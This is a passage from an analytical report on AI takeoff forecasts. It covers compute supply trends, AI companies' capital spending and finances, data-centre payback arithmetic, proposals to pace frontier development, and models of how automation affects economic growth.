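1. Convert the headline into one unit. Davidson and Houlden's "three years of progress in one" means six years of software progress, because software provided only half of past progress. Quoting the six would make the same result sound twice as dramatic.

2. Switch off the feedback. Kokotajlo's simple uplift calculation contains no feedback loop and still gives an automated coder by May 2028, only six months later than Kokotajlo's overall August forecast. Most of that forecast therefore comes from a trend in uplift and not from a theory of self-improvement.

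3. Move each guess to the end of its plausible range. If coding uplift in August 2026 was 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound, the same calculation gives spring 2030. If it was 4, as Anthropic's staff reported, the answer is September 2027.

4. Score the inputs separately from the final date. Someone who had checked only the spending figures in Davidson's 2023 model would have thought it was doing well, while its estimate of algorithmic progress was far too low.

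5. Find out whether the modellers saw the results while they were choosing the inputs. The AI Futures team tried not to look and admits that it may have been biased anyway. Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift model before choosing the uplift settings. The agreement between the three August methods is weaker evidence for that reason.

6. Look for a step that the model assumes without evidence. The AI Futures team calls its conversion of research ability into general ability very rough. Tadepalli points out that people who expect slow progress often dispute exactly this step, because AI may need data from fields where nobody can check an answer quickly. METR's report covers only AI research, so it gives them no reason to change their minds about how soon such an AI would match top experts in everything else.

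## Projecting the supply of compute

A takeoff model has to either hold the supply of chips fixed or forecast how fast it will grow.

Compute would matter even if better software drove all the acceleration, because the number of chips limits how many automated researchers a company can run and how many experiments they can do. If the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, a software intelligence explosion would start with about six times as many chips if it began two years later. A chip shortage would slow progress most if human researchers were still doing much of the work, because progress would then depend more on bigger training runs.

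### Stock, company share and training runs

A claim that compute is growing fourfold a year could be about the world's stock of AI chips, the chips one company uses, or the computation in its largest training run. These have grown at different rates:

| Quantity | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| New chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2023–2025 | About 4 times |
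| Largest training runs, since 2020 | About 5 times |

The first figure is the source of the common statement that AI computing capacity doubles every seven months. Epoch AI calculates it from the total computing power of AI chips from all the major designers. The second figure is newer and measures sales. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. There were signs of a further slowdown, but they weren't statistically significant and might reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

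If sales grow more slowly than the stock, the stock's growth must slow too. Chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip used as the standard unit. The stock had tripled that year, so about 13 million H100-equivalents were new. If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, companies would add about 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the stock would grow 2.7-fold in the first year and 2.6-fold in the second. A forecast that assumes 3.3-fold annual growth through 2030 is therefore somewhat optimistic.

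### How much one company can get

The leading AI companies can increase their compute faster than the world's stock of it grows by taking a larger share. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, which was still only 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta together probably had less than half of the total.

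A company can also rent chips that a rival has already installed. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to take over all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. This gave Anthropic at least 300,000 H100-equivalents without adding any to the world's stock.

That kind of growth cannot continue indefinitely. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. If the world's stock grows only 2.5-fold a year, as the sales figures suggest it soon will, the two companies would need all of it in about three and a half years.

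In late 2026, Anthropic's compute spending was still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is an imperfect guide to computing power. Better chips provide more computing power per dollar, but the price of renting them rose about 30% in early 2026.

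### The largest training runs

Outsiders know least about the training runs. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of fourfold to sixfold. The largest run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Data since 2024 are scarce, so outsiders can't be sure that the trend has continued.

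Enough compute exists for a larger training run than Grok 4's. A data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 chips, each of which can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the site would do about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in three months, four times as many as it took to train Grok 4. If training compute kept growing on trend after Grok 4, a run at the end of 2026 would need about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same site about seven months.

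Longer training runs have supplied part of the growth in training compute. Training time has increased about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. A company that started later with better chips and methods would overtake a longer run. If training time stopped growing and nothing else changed, the fivefold trend would fall to about 3.6-fold a year. If companies shortened their runs during a software intelligence explosion, growth in training compute would slow even more.

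### Experiments, final training and customers

Later data are broadly consistent with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses information that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai published when they went public. Cunningham and colleagues report that the split at these companies was similar to OpenAI's, as it was for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

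None of these later figures comes from a leading American company. Besides tests of new ideas, "experiments" includes generating synthetic data and training models that companies never release, so the share that automated researchers could use to test their ideas may be well below 90%.

Because final training uses a low share of compute, companies can keep expanding their training runs for a while if growth in their chip supply slows. Suppose a company's compute grows 2.5-fold a year but it wants its training runs to grow fivefold. It has to double the share of compute that goes to final training each year, from 10% to 20%, then 40%, then 80%. After three years, it has little compute left to shift and has given up most of its experiments.

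Running AI to do research is a growing use of the same chips. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month in autumn 2026. At that rate, usage would grow about 4,000-fold in a year, so the pace can't last long. Well before then, the company would have to take chips from experiments or customers.

The usual measure of compute may understate how many AI workers the new chips can run. Running agents depends on a chip's memory and its connections to other chips as well as its raw speed. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, according to an index that takes these factors into account, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The automated workforce could therefore grow considerably faster than the number of experiments it can run.

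### Chips and memory

An advanced AI chip needs a processor made with the latest techniques, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process that joins them. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging by value, but only about 12% of the advanced processor supply, according to Epoch AI.

AI companies could get about eight times as many processors by outbidding the makers of phones and computers, though at a high price. They already buy almost all the memory and packaging, so any growth in those has to come from new factories or better designs.

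Packaging was the main shortage in late 2024 and early 2025. Since then, costs have shifted towards memory. Epoch AI calculates that memory rose from 52% to 63% of spending on AI chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Memory also limits how much AI compute China can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory.

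None of this had stopped growth by late 2026. Broadcom's shipments of the chips it makes with Google had twice as much total computing power in the third quarter as in the second, although the number of chips rose by only about 65%.

### Electricity

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI found separately that the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. At these rates, power grows 2.3-fold a year and computing 3.3-fold, which implies that the newest sites get about 43% more computing from each watt every year.

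If the world's stock of compute grew 2.5-fold a year with the same gain in efficiency, its power demand would rise about 1.75-fold a year, or 16-fold in five years. AI chips already draw tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York State's power use. Sixteen times that would be several hundred gigawatts, and the entire United States uses about 500 on average. Power is unlikely to prevent another year or two of growth, but continuing the trend into the 2030s would require expanding the electricity supply enormously.

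### Construction time

The largest data centres now go from empty land to operation in under two years. Bigger projects should take longer, since they may need new power plants, transmission lines and chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds a year to the time between deciding to invest and having working chips.

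At 3.3-fold growth a year, a tenfold increase takes about 1.9 years. If each tenfold increase takes a year longer, or 2.9 years, growth falls to about 2.2-fold a year. In Epoch AI's projection, this delay moves the first trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. The extra year is a rule of thumb, and the fast construction of recent sites suggests it may be too pessimistic for the next few years.

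### Local opposition

At least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after local opposition, according to an *Economist* article that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion.

That is only about what the industry spends in a month at 2026 rates, and developers can often build somewhere else. Opposition would matter more if it spread to most of the places with spare power, or if states and national governments began to restrict construction. Even a six-month delay would hurt a company whose compute was otherwise growing fourfold a year, because it would have half as much as planned.

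### Years until spending reaches a ceiling

Funding could limit the supply of compute even if companies can build everything they need. AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1% of world output. The big cloud companies were increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year.

The same $1 trillion is about 3% of US output, but that comparison can mislead because not all of the buildout is in the US. Investment in computing infrastructure within the country was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. Capital spending also includes more than chips. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that some of the cloud companies' nearly $700 billion for the year goes towards leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems.

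The number of years until spending reaches a ceiling is

$$t = \frac{\ln(c/s)}{\ln(G_I/G_Y)}$$

where $s$ is AI's present share of output, $c$ is the ceiling, and $G_I$ and $G_Y$ are the factors by which AI investment and output grow each year. Take a present share of 1%, and let world output grow 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. A ceiling of 3% would triple AI's present share. A ceiling of 10% would take more than a third of all the investment the world now makes, in everything from housing to roads.

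The calculation also depends on how much computing each dollar buys. This has risen by an average of 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, 70% more spending buys about 2.5 times as much computing, which matches the growth in chip sales.

| Yearly growth in spending | Yearly growth in compute bought | Years to reach 3% | Years to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.9 times | 5.1 | 10.8 |
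| 1.7 times | 2.5 times | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| 2.7 times | 4 times | 1.2 | 2.5 |

At the present rate, spending reaches the lower ceiling in early 2029 and the higher one in late 2031. More than tripling the ceiling delays this by only two and a half years, so the exact ceiling matters less than one might expect. The last row shows what it would take for total sales to keep up with companies that want four times as much compute each year as the year before.

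After reaching the ceiling, spending could still rise 5% a year with the economy, and better chips would turn that into about 1.56 times as much computing each year. A thousandfold increase would then take more than 15 years, compared with a little over four if computing kept growing fivefold each year, as it has in recent training runs. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the recent pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success, and that repeating this decade's growth in pretraining compute would then take until about 2050.

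The economist Basil Halperin calls this problem "running out of GDP". Cunningham and colleagues, who include Halperin, summarise his forthcoming paper as arguing that productivity may not grow fast enough to support continued investment in AI research. This is an objection to projections that extend the trend in compute to 2035 without also extending the trend in spending. If AI spending grew by 70% a year, it would exceed total world output in under ten years.

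AI itself could raise the ceiling on spending by making the economy grow faster. But once spending stops rising as a share of output, it can grow 70% a year only if output does too, and ordinary productivity gains would raise output far more slowly than that. The ceiling is therefore a strong argument against today's trend continuing for long, but a much weaker one against an acceleration that begins before 2030, while spending can still rise as a share of output.

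### What slower growth in compute would do to capability

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much a slowdown would delay longer time horizons. In their model, more compute helps in two ways. It makes training runs larger, and it allows more experiments, which improve algorithms. The growth rate of the horizon is then

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(1 + r)\,g_C$$

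where $g_C$ is the growth rate of research compute, $r$ is the returns to research, and $\varepsilon$ is the percentage increase in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms. Both growth rates are logarithmic. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

They estimate $\varepsilon$ at about 0.45, which means that ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long. The estimate comes from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, in which models of different sizes use nearly the same methods. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, though it flattened somewhat for the largest models, and the authors don't consider two families decisive. With their value of 0.95 for $r$, the formula gives:

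| Yearly growth in compute | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|
| 4 times | 7 months |
| 2.5 times | 10 months |
| 2 times | 14 months |
| 1.56 times (spending at its ceiling) | 21 months |

Under OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its spending, compute growth slows from about 2028, and the model's date for AI with a one-month horizon moves from 2029 to 2033. That delay grows from four years to seven if the AI has to succeed 80% of the time instead of half the time. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown begins. If the flattening in the largest models is real, even AI with a one-week horizon arrives seven years late instead of two.

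These dates already look too late. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. Under the formula, that would require compute to grow about ninefold a year, but OpenAI's grew about fourfold. Something else, such as the invention of reasoning models, must have contributed, so the horizon depends less strictly on compute than it does in the model. The table is a better guide to the relative size of a slowdown than to the speed of progress in any particular year.

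### Whether software could make up the difference

The model assumes that experiment compute is the only input to better algorithms, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their forecast to the period before any such explosion. In an earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the horizon's growth "somewhat", and more investment in algorithms to make up part of the loss. METR also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, which would speed up the horizon's growth.

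An appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' paper makes it possible to estimate how much help would be enough. It adds human researchers to the model, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute. Suppose a company's compute growth falls from fourfold to twofold a year. To keep the horizon growing at its old rate, research labour has to grow faster:

- If labour has a weight of two thirds in research, as in the appendix, AI would have to multiply the researchers' output about fourfold every year.
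- If labour's weight is one third, as Ho and Whitfill estimated elsewhere, AI would have to multiply it about 37-fold every year.

Kwa estimates a 2.5-fold total gain in researchers' productivity at Anthropic, which suggests that AI's help in 2026 was not yet enough to offset such a slowdown, even with the more favourable weight. Full automation could offset it, at least for a while, because it might add hundreds of times as much labour at once. Chan and colleagues calculate that even today's pace of efficiency gains would then expand the automated workforce 100-fold over months or years.

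Limits on spending and on the leading companies' share of the world's chips both start to slow the growth of compute between about 2029 and 2032. If AI can do the work of human researchers by 2027 or 2028, as the AI Futures Project expects, the slowdown will come too late to prevent it. If AI is still some way from that point in 2030, getting there could take much longer than today's trends suggest, because much of the growth in compute that has driven progress so far would by then be gone.

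## Judging whether revenue and finance can sustain the build-out

Investment in AI could stall long before it reaches 3% or 10% of world output, because the people financing it have to believe they will get their money back. By late 2026 revenue was growing very fast, but AI companies had promised to spend many times what they were earning.

### Capital spending by the large cloud companies

Four companies provide much of the money for the build-out. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined capital spending at over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) adds figures for Amazon's cash flow and Microsoft's spending.

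| Company | Third-quarter spending | Plan for 2026 | Free cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $220 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Google | $51.4 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion in the quarter |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $135–145 billion | Negative in the quarter |

Free cash flow is the money a company has left from its operations after capital spending. The four companies' combined free cash flow was $62 billion over 12 months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027, about $270 billion more than in 2026. To do that, they would have to earn or borrow roughly $200 billion more. Google had already announced a plan to raise $80 billion for its build-out, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

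A rise to $1 trillion would also be a slowdown, to 37% growth from about 70% a year recently. Allowing for better chips, the four companies would buy about twice as much computing power in 2027 as in 2026, instead of 2.5 times as much.

### Revenue, losses and borrowing at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.1 billion in 2025, but the company lost $21 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027. It also expects revenue to triple, from $35 billion to $105 billion.

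If OpenAI earns about $12.5 billion in the last quarter of 2026, its revenue would have to grow about 32% in every quarter of 2027 to reach the forecast total. Revenue grew about 50% in the third quarter of 2026, so the forecast is not absurd. But OpenAI's figures warrant some caution. In October it reported annualized revenue of about $50 billion, which was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026).

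Anthropic is much closer to breaking even. In the last quarter of 2025 it earned less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure. By the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. It made an operating profit of $974 million that quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the next. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the change to $5 billion of extra, short-term computing power. Growth also slowed, from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 46% in the third.

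| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $13.5 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Latest fundraising | Seeking $20 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation | Raised over $100 billion at $1.5 trillion |

Excluding pay in shares, OpenAI's loss was $10.9 billion. Headlines about Anthropic often give a far larger loss. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a net loss of $104 billion for nine months, but $94 billion of that was an accounting adjustment related to financing agreements, rather than money Anthropic spent.

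Anthropic's main financial risk is its future bills. It has committed to spend $895 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion within 12 months. That $70 billion is about as much as it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Paying the rest evenly over the following nine years would cost about $92 billion a year. Tully calculates that Anthropic can't cancel $441 billion of its large contracts, even if it doesn't need the capacity. It can pay for the next year or two out of cash, since it held $122 billion before it listed its shares in November.

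OpenAI has less room to raise money. It has no rating from the major credit agencies, which makes borrowing expensive, and it has given investors extra time to join its $20 billion funding round. In July, before its spending overran, it told investors it expected to burn $278 billion from 2026 to 2030. To raise that much by selling shares at its present valuation, it would have to sell more than a fifth of the company.

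### Why companies spend ahead of revenue

AI companies' largest potential source of revenue is the money employers now spend on wages. Anthropic has told investors that its market could be worth $30 trillion, and a venture capitalist told Fortune, for *Anthropic wants investors to believe its market is worth $30 trillion* (2026), that such a market is essentially all the pay for work that AI could do. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $108 billion a year at their third-quarter rate, less than 0.4% of that. The $30 trillion figure is an upper limit on sales and a poor forecast of them, because customers will switch only if AI costs less than staff, and competition between AI companies will push prices down further. The best sign that businesses will pay is that Anthropic had 11,900 customers spending over $100,000 a year by the time it filed to go public, up from 950 in September 2025.

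AI companies also want to automate their own research before their rivals do. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this as the core of Anthropic's business plan and notes that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Anthropic gave up a profitable quarter to get $5 billion of short-term compute, which fits this motive, but it may instead have needed the chips to serve customers.

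The cloud companies seem to have a different motive. Fitzgerald counted how often they mention superintelligence when they report results, and found no mentions from Amazon or Google. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justifies the spending by pointing to customers' demand for cloud services, and expects that business to grow more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. The largest spenders might therefore keep spending after a setback in automating AI research, but a drop in demand for cloud computing would stop them.

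Fear of falling behind is hard to distinguish from optimism, since both lead to more spending. Jassy says spreading the investment over 25 years might be more convenient, but would mean missing the opportunity. Google said it would increase spending significantly in 2027 even though its free cash flow had turned negative. Microsoft cut its 2026 plan by $5 billion, but only because suppliers were late, and it said demand still exceeded supply. Anthropic's third quarter shows that the fear is reasonable. Its growth slowed, and Mowshowitz thinks this was partly because customers disliked several of its models while OpenAI's were impressive. But if customers switch that easily, being first brings in extra revenue only temporarily, and a company has to keep spending to stay ahead.

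Companies also expect lower prices to create new uses. Epoch AI estimates that the price of AI is falling 13-fold a year, so revenue rises only if customers use more than 13 times as much each year. So far they have. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold in a year, and MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of it came from charges for usage. If Anthropic's prices for a given level of ability fell as fast as Epoch AI's average, usage would have risen about 160-fold. This estimate is rough, because many customers buy a better model at the old price rather than the old model at a lower price.

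Meta is making a riskier bet on falling costs. Its personal agent, Muse, uses so much computing power that Meta says costs must fall before it can make a profit. The company expects to make Muse more than ten times cheaper to run within a year.

### The payback sum for one data centre

The revenue that a data centre has to bring in each year is roughly

$$C\left(\frac{1}{T}+k\right)+R$$

where $C$ is what it cost to build and equip, $T$ is how many years the chips last, $k$ is the yearly return that lenders and shareholders require, and $R$ is the yearly running cost.

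Suppose a large site costs $40 billion, investors want 10% a year, and electricity, staff and repairs cost $2 billion. Google assumes that its servers last six years. The sum is then:

1. Replacing the equipment over six years costs $40 billion / 6, or $6.7 billion a year.
2. Investors want 10% of $40 billion, or $4 billion.
3. With running costs, the site has to bring in $12.7 billion a year.

If the chips last only three years, the first item doubles to $13.3 billion and the total rises to $19.3 billion. The same sum with more expensive finance gives:

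| Life of the chips | Investors want 10% | Investors want 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $12.7 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 3 years | $19.3 billion | $21.3 billion |

Halving the chips' lifespan adds more than three times as much to the cost as raising the required return from 10% to 15%.

These totals are slightly too high because they include a return on the whole $40 billion every year, even after the owner has paid some of it back. Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would bring the 10% figures down to $11.2 billion and $18.1 billion. Buildings also last longer than chips. Tully puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost, and if the rest lasts 20 years, the simple sum gives $11.7 billion and $17.1 billion.

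If an AI company rented the whole site for $12.7 billion a year and earned $2.08 per dollar of computing, as Anthropic did in its best quarter, its customers would pay it about $26 billion a year. That equals the salaries of 264,000 workers earning $100,000 each. The AI would have to do more work than those workers, since customers want to save money.

Nobody knows how long a chip life to assume. Chips can run for six years, but after three they compete with new ones that offer 3.3 times as much computing for the same money. If rents fell in step, a chip would earn about three quarters of its six-year revenue in the first three years, so weak demand would reduce its revenue most if it came early. Chip rents rose in early 2026 because of a shortage, but by early December the news site The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rents.

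The same calculation gives a rough test of the whole build-out. If all of the four companies' $730 billion of spending for 2026 had to pay for itself on these terms, it would require about $230 billion of extra revenue a year if chips last six years, or $350 billion if they last three. OpenAI and Anthropic together were bringing in revenue at a rate of $108 billion a year. The cloud companies have other AI revenue, and some of their spending has nothing to do with AI, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest. But each further year of building would require more revenue on top of that. Investors can reasonably expect to be repaid if AI revenue triples in 2027, as OpenAI forecasts for itself, but they would lose a great deal of money if growth fell to 30% a year.

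### Whether the value lies in research or in ordinary work

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Epoch AI, 2025) that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary jobs throughout the economy. They dispute the view, which they attribute to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, among others, that AI will matter mainly by speeding up research.

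The summary in *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* attributes only about 20% of past growth in labour productivity to research and development. It also argues that a researcher's job takes many different skills, so AI able to do all of it could do most other jobs too. By then, ordinary work would already be bringing in far more money.

Opponents of Erdil and Barnett can reply that the 20% comes from a period when researchers were scarce. Automation could increase research effort a thousandfold, and the historical share is a poor guide to what would happen then. AI research might also be easier to automate than other jobs, since computers can check many of its results. In a discussion of *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Barnett agrees that AI will eventually match or surpass people at virtually everything, but denies that this makes research the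 main source of value.

For investors, the dispute is about when the money arrives. If AI's value lies in ordinary work, each improvement brings in new customers, and revenue can pay for data centres as companies build them. If it lies in automated research, investors may have to cover losses for years before one company gets a large reward. Revenue so far has come from customers' ordinary work, especially programming, which supports Erdil and Barnett's view that the value lies there. But Cunningham and colleagues note that the two sources of value can reinforce each other, because higher output can pay for the compute and data that AI research needs.

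Tamay Besiroglu, Erdil's business partner, said in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Patel that $100 billion a year in revenue at OpenAI would not be a big surprise. Revenue of $500 billion would be, and it would change his mind about how close AI is to doing all remote work. OpenAI forecasts revenue of only slightly more than $100 billion for 2027.

### Evidence on adoption and benefit

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. At the start of 2026, about 70% of firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on either employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

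Even that modest gain of 1.4%, applied to $30 trillion of wages, would be worth $420 billion a year, more than the $230 billion or $350 billion that the payback calculation requires. To earn the required amount, AI companies would have to capture most of the gain, but customers normally keep a large part of it. The survey also came before most of the growth in Anthropic's large customers, so it is a better guide to how slowly firms change than to what AI could do for them by December.

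Consumers seem to get a lot of value from AI that never becomes revenue. Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2026) estimate this value from how much people would have to be paid to give up AI tools, and put the benefit to Americans at well over $100 billion a year. People's answers are imprecise because they rarely face that choice. OpenAI is trying to turn some of this value into revenue through advertising, which in August was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year. So although consumer value is good evidence that AI is useful, it is only weak evidence that AI can repay investors.

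The supply of AI labour could also grow faster than the demand for it. Epoch AI calculates that the build-out could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. If firms take years to find work for these agents, rents will fall and the three-year payback calculation will be more accurate, even if the agents are excellent.

### The fall in AI shares

Investors became much more nervous in the autumn of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had its worst day ever in late October, losing almost 13% of its value after disappointing results that included slower growth in search. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology shares, fell 5.5%, which left it about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters (2026), in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day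 in a year*, cited worries about financing, returns on AI spending and political opposition to data centres. Chip makers did worse, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (2026).

When a company's share price falls, it has to sell more of itself to raise the same amount of money. Anthropic sold about 7% of itself to raise $100 billion, and at half the valuation it would have had to sell 13%. Anthropic could bear that, but OpenAI is more vulnerable because it still has to cover $40 billion of losses in 2027. Two of its investors told the *Financial Times* that it might have to go public below its current valuation. If OpenAI couldn't raise the money, it would probably have to cut the computing power it uses for research.

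A crash could help a rival with cash by letting it rent the abandoned chips cheaply. The leading company might then have more computing power than it would have had in a boom, and its research could speed up while the rest of the industry's slowed down.

The effect on the world's supply of chips would also take time. Suppose spending on AI chips stops growing after 2026 but doesn't fall. Because chips keep improving, the world would still go from the equivalent of about 53 million H100s at the end of 2026 to about 175 million at the end of 2028, compared with about 340 million on the recent trend. A freeze in spending would therefore do little to prevent an intelligence explosion that started in 2027, but it could noticeably delay one that needed the chips of 2029. A collapse in spending would have an effect sooner.

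### Cheap open-weight models

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its maker can't charge much for it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts the best one in December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. US companies including Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese open-weight models (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026).

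If a new model costs $3 billion to develop and has no close competitor for three months, its maker has to earn $1 billion a month above running costs to recover the development cost in that time. So far many customers have been willing to pay for a leading model; otherwise Anthropic's revenue couldn't have grown 46% in a quarter. Brand, support and reliability probably help too.

Open-weight models threaten OpenAI and Anthropic more than they threaten the cloud companies, which can rent out chips whichever model runs on them. If competition from open-weight models pushed prices down far enough, the leading AI companies would have less to spend on research, and the frontier would advance more slowly. But weaker companies would catch up faster, and more people could use capable models for their own AI research. Overall progress might not slow much unless the followers depend on copying the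 leaders.

### Proposals to pace development

Some people in the industry want governments to slow AI development. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a more detailed plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

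The wait would lengthen each cycle of the feedback loop. If a company improves its research AI once a year, an extra 60 to 90 days slows the cycle by about 15% to 20%. If it does so every three months, each cycle takes five or six months instead, nearly twice as long. The rule would slow progress only slightly at an ordinary pace, but much more during an intelligence explosion. Progress would slow by less than this because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. The effect on revenue could also be small, provided companies could sell the new model in the meantime.

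David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies shape regulation to protect themselves from competitors, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). His concern is fair for the testing and paperwork, which a company with Anthropic's resources could afford much more easily than a start-up. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would mainly delay whichever company had the strongest model.

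Competition is a more serious obstacle to the wait. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus, the company commits to accepting outside evaluators but holds that the other measures must apply to the whole industry. A 90-day wait is about as long as the lead over the best Chinese open-weight model, so if only American companies had to wait, Moonshot could use the time to catch up, and the pressure to abandon the rule would grow with each new model.

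## Translating AI capability into economic growth

Even if money and regulation allow AI to improve very quickly, the economy may not grow much faster. Computers are a precedent. The economist Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that an ordinary desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. Over that period, the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

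AI might be different from earlier technologies because it could eventually do every kind of work, including research. Some economists think this could make growth explosive, about ten times as fast as today's. Others think the work AI can't do will limit growth to a few percent a year for decades.

### How a few human tasks can hold back output

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones set out the standard model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In the model, production consists of many tasks, and machines can do only some of them. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, so a hospital with unlimited free diagnosis still needs nurses.

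With $n$ equally costly tasks, output is

$$Y = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Y_i^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where $Y_i$ is how much of task $i$ gets done, as a multiple of today's amount. Suppose there are 20 tasks and the elasticity, $\sigma$, is 0.3, the main value in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Then $\rho$ is about −2.33.

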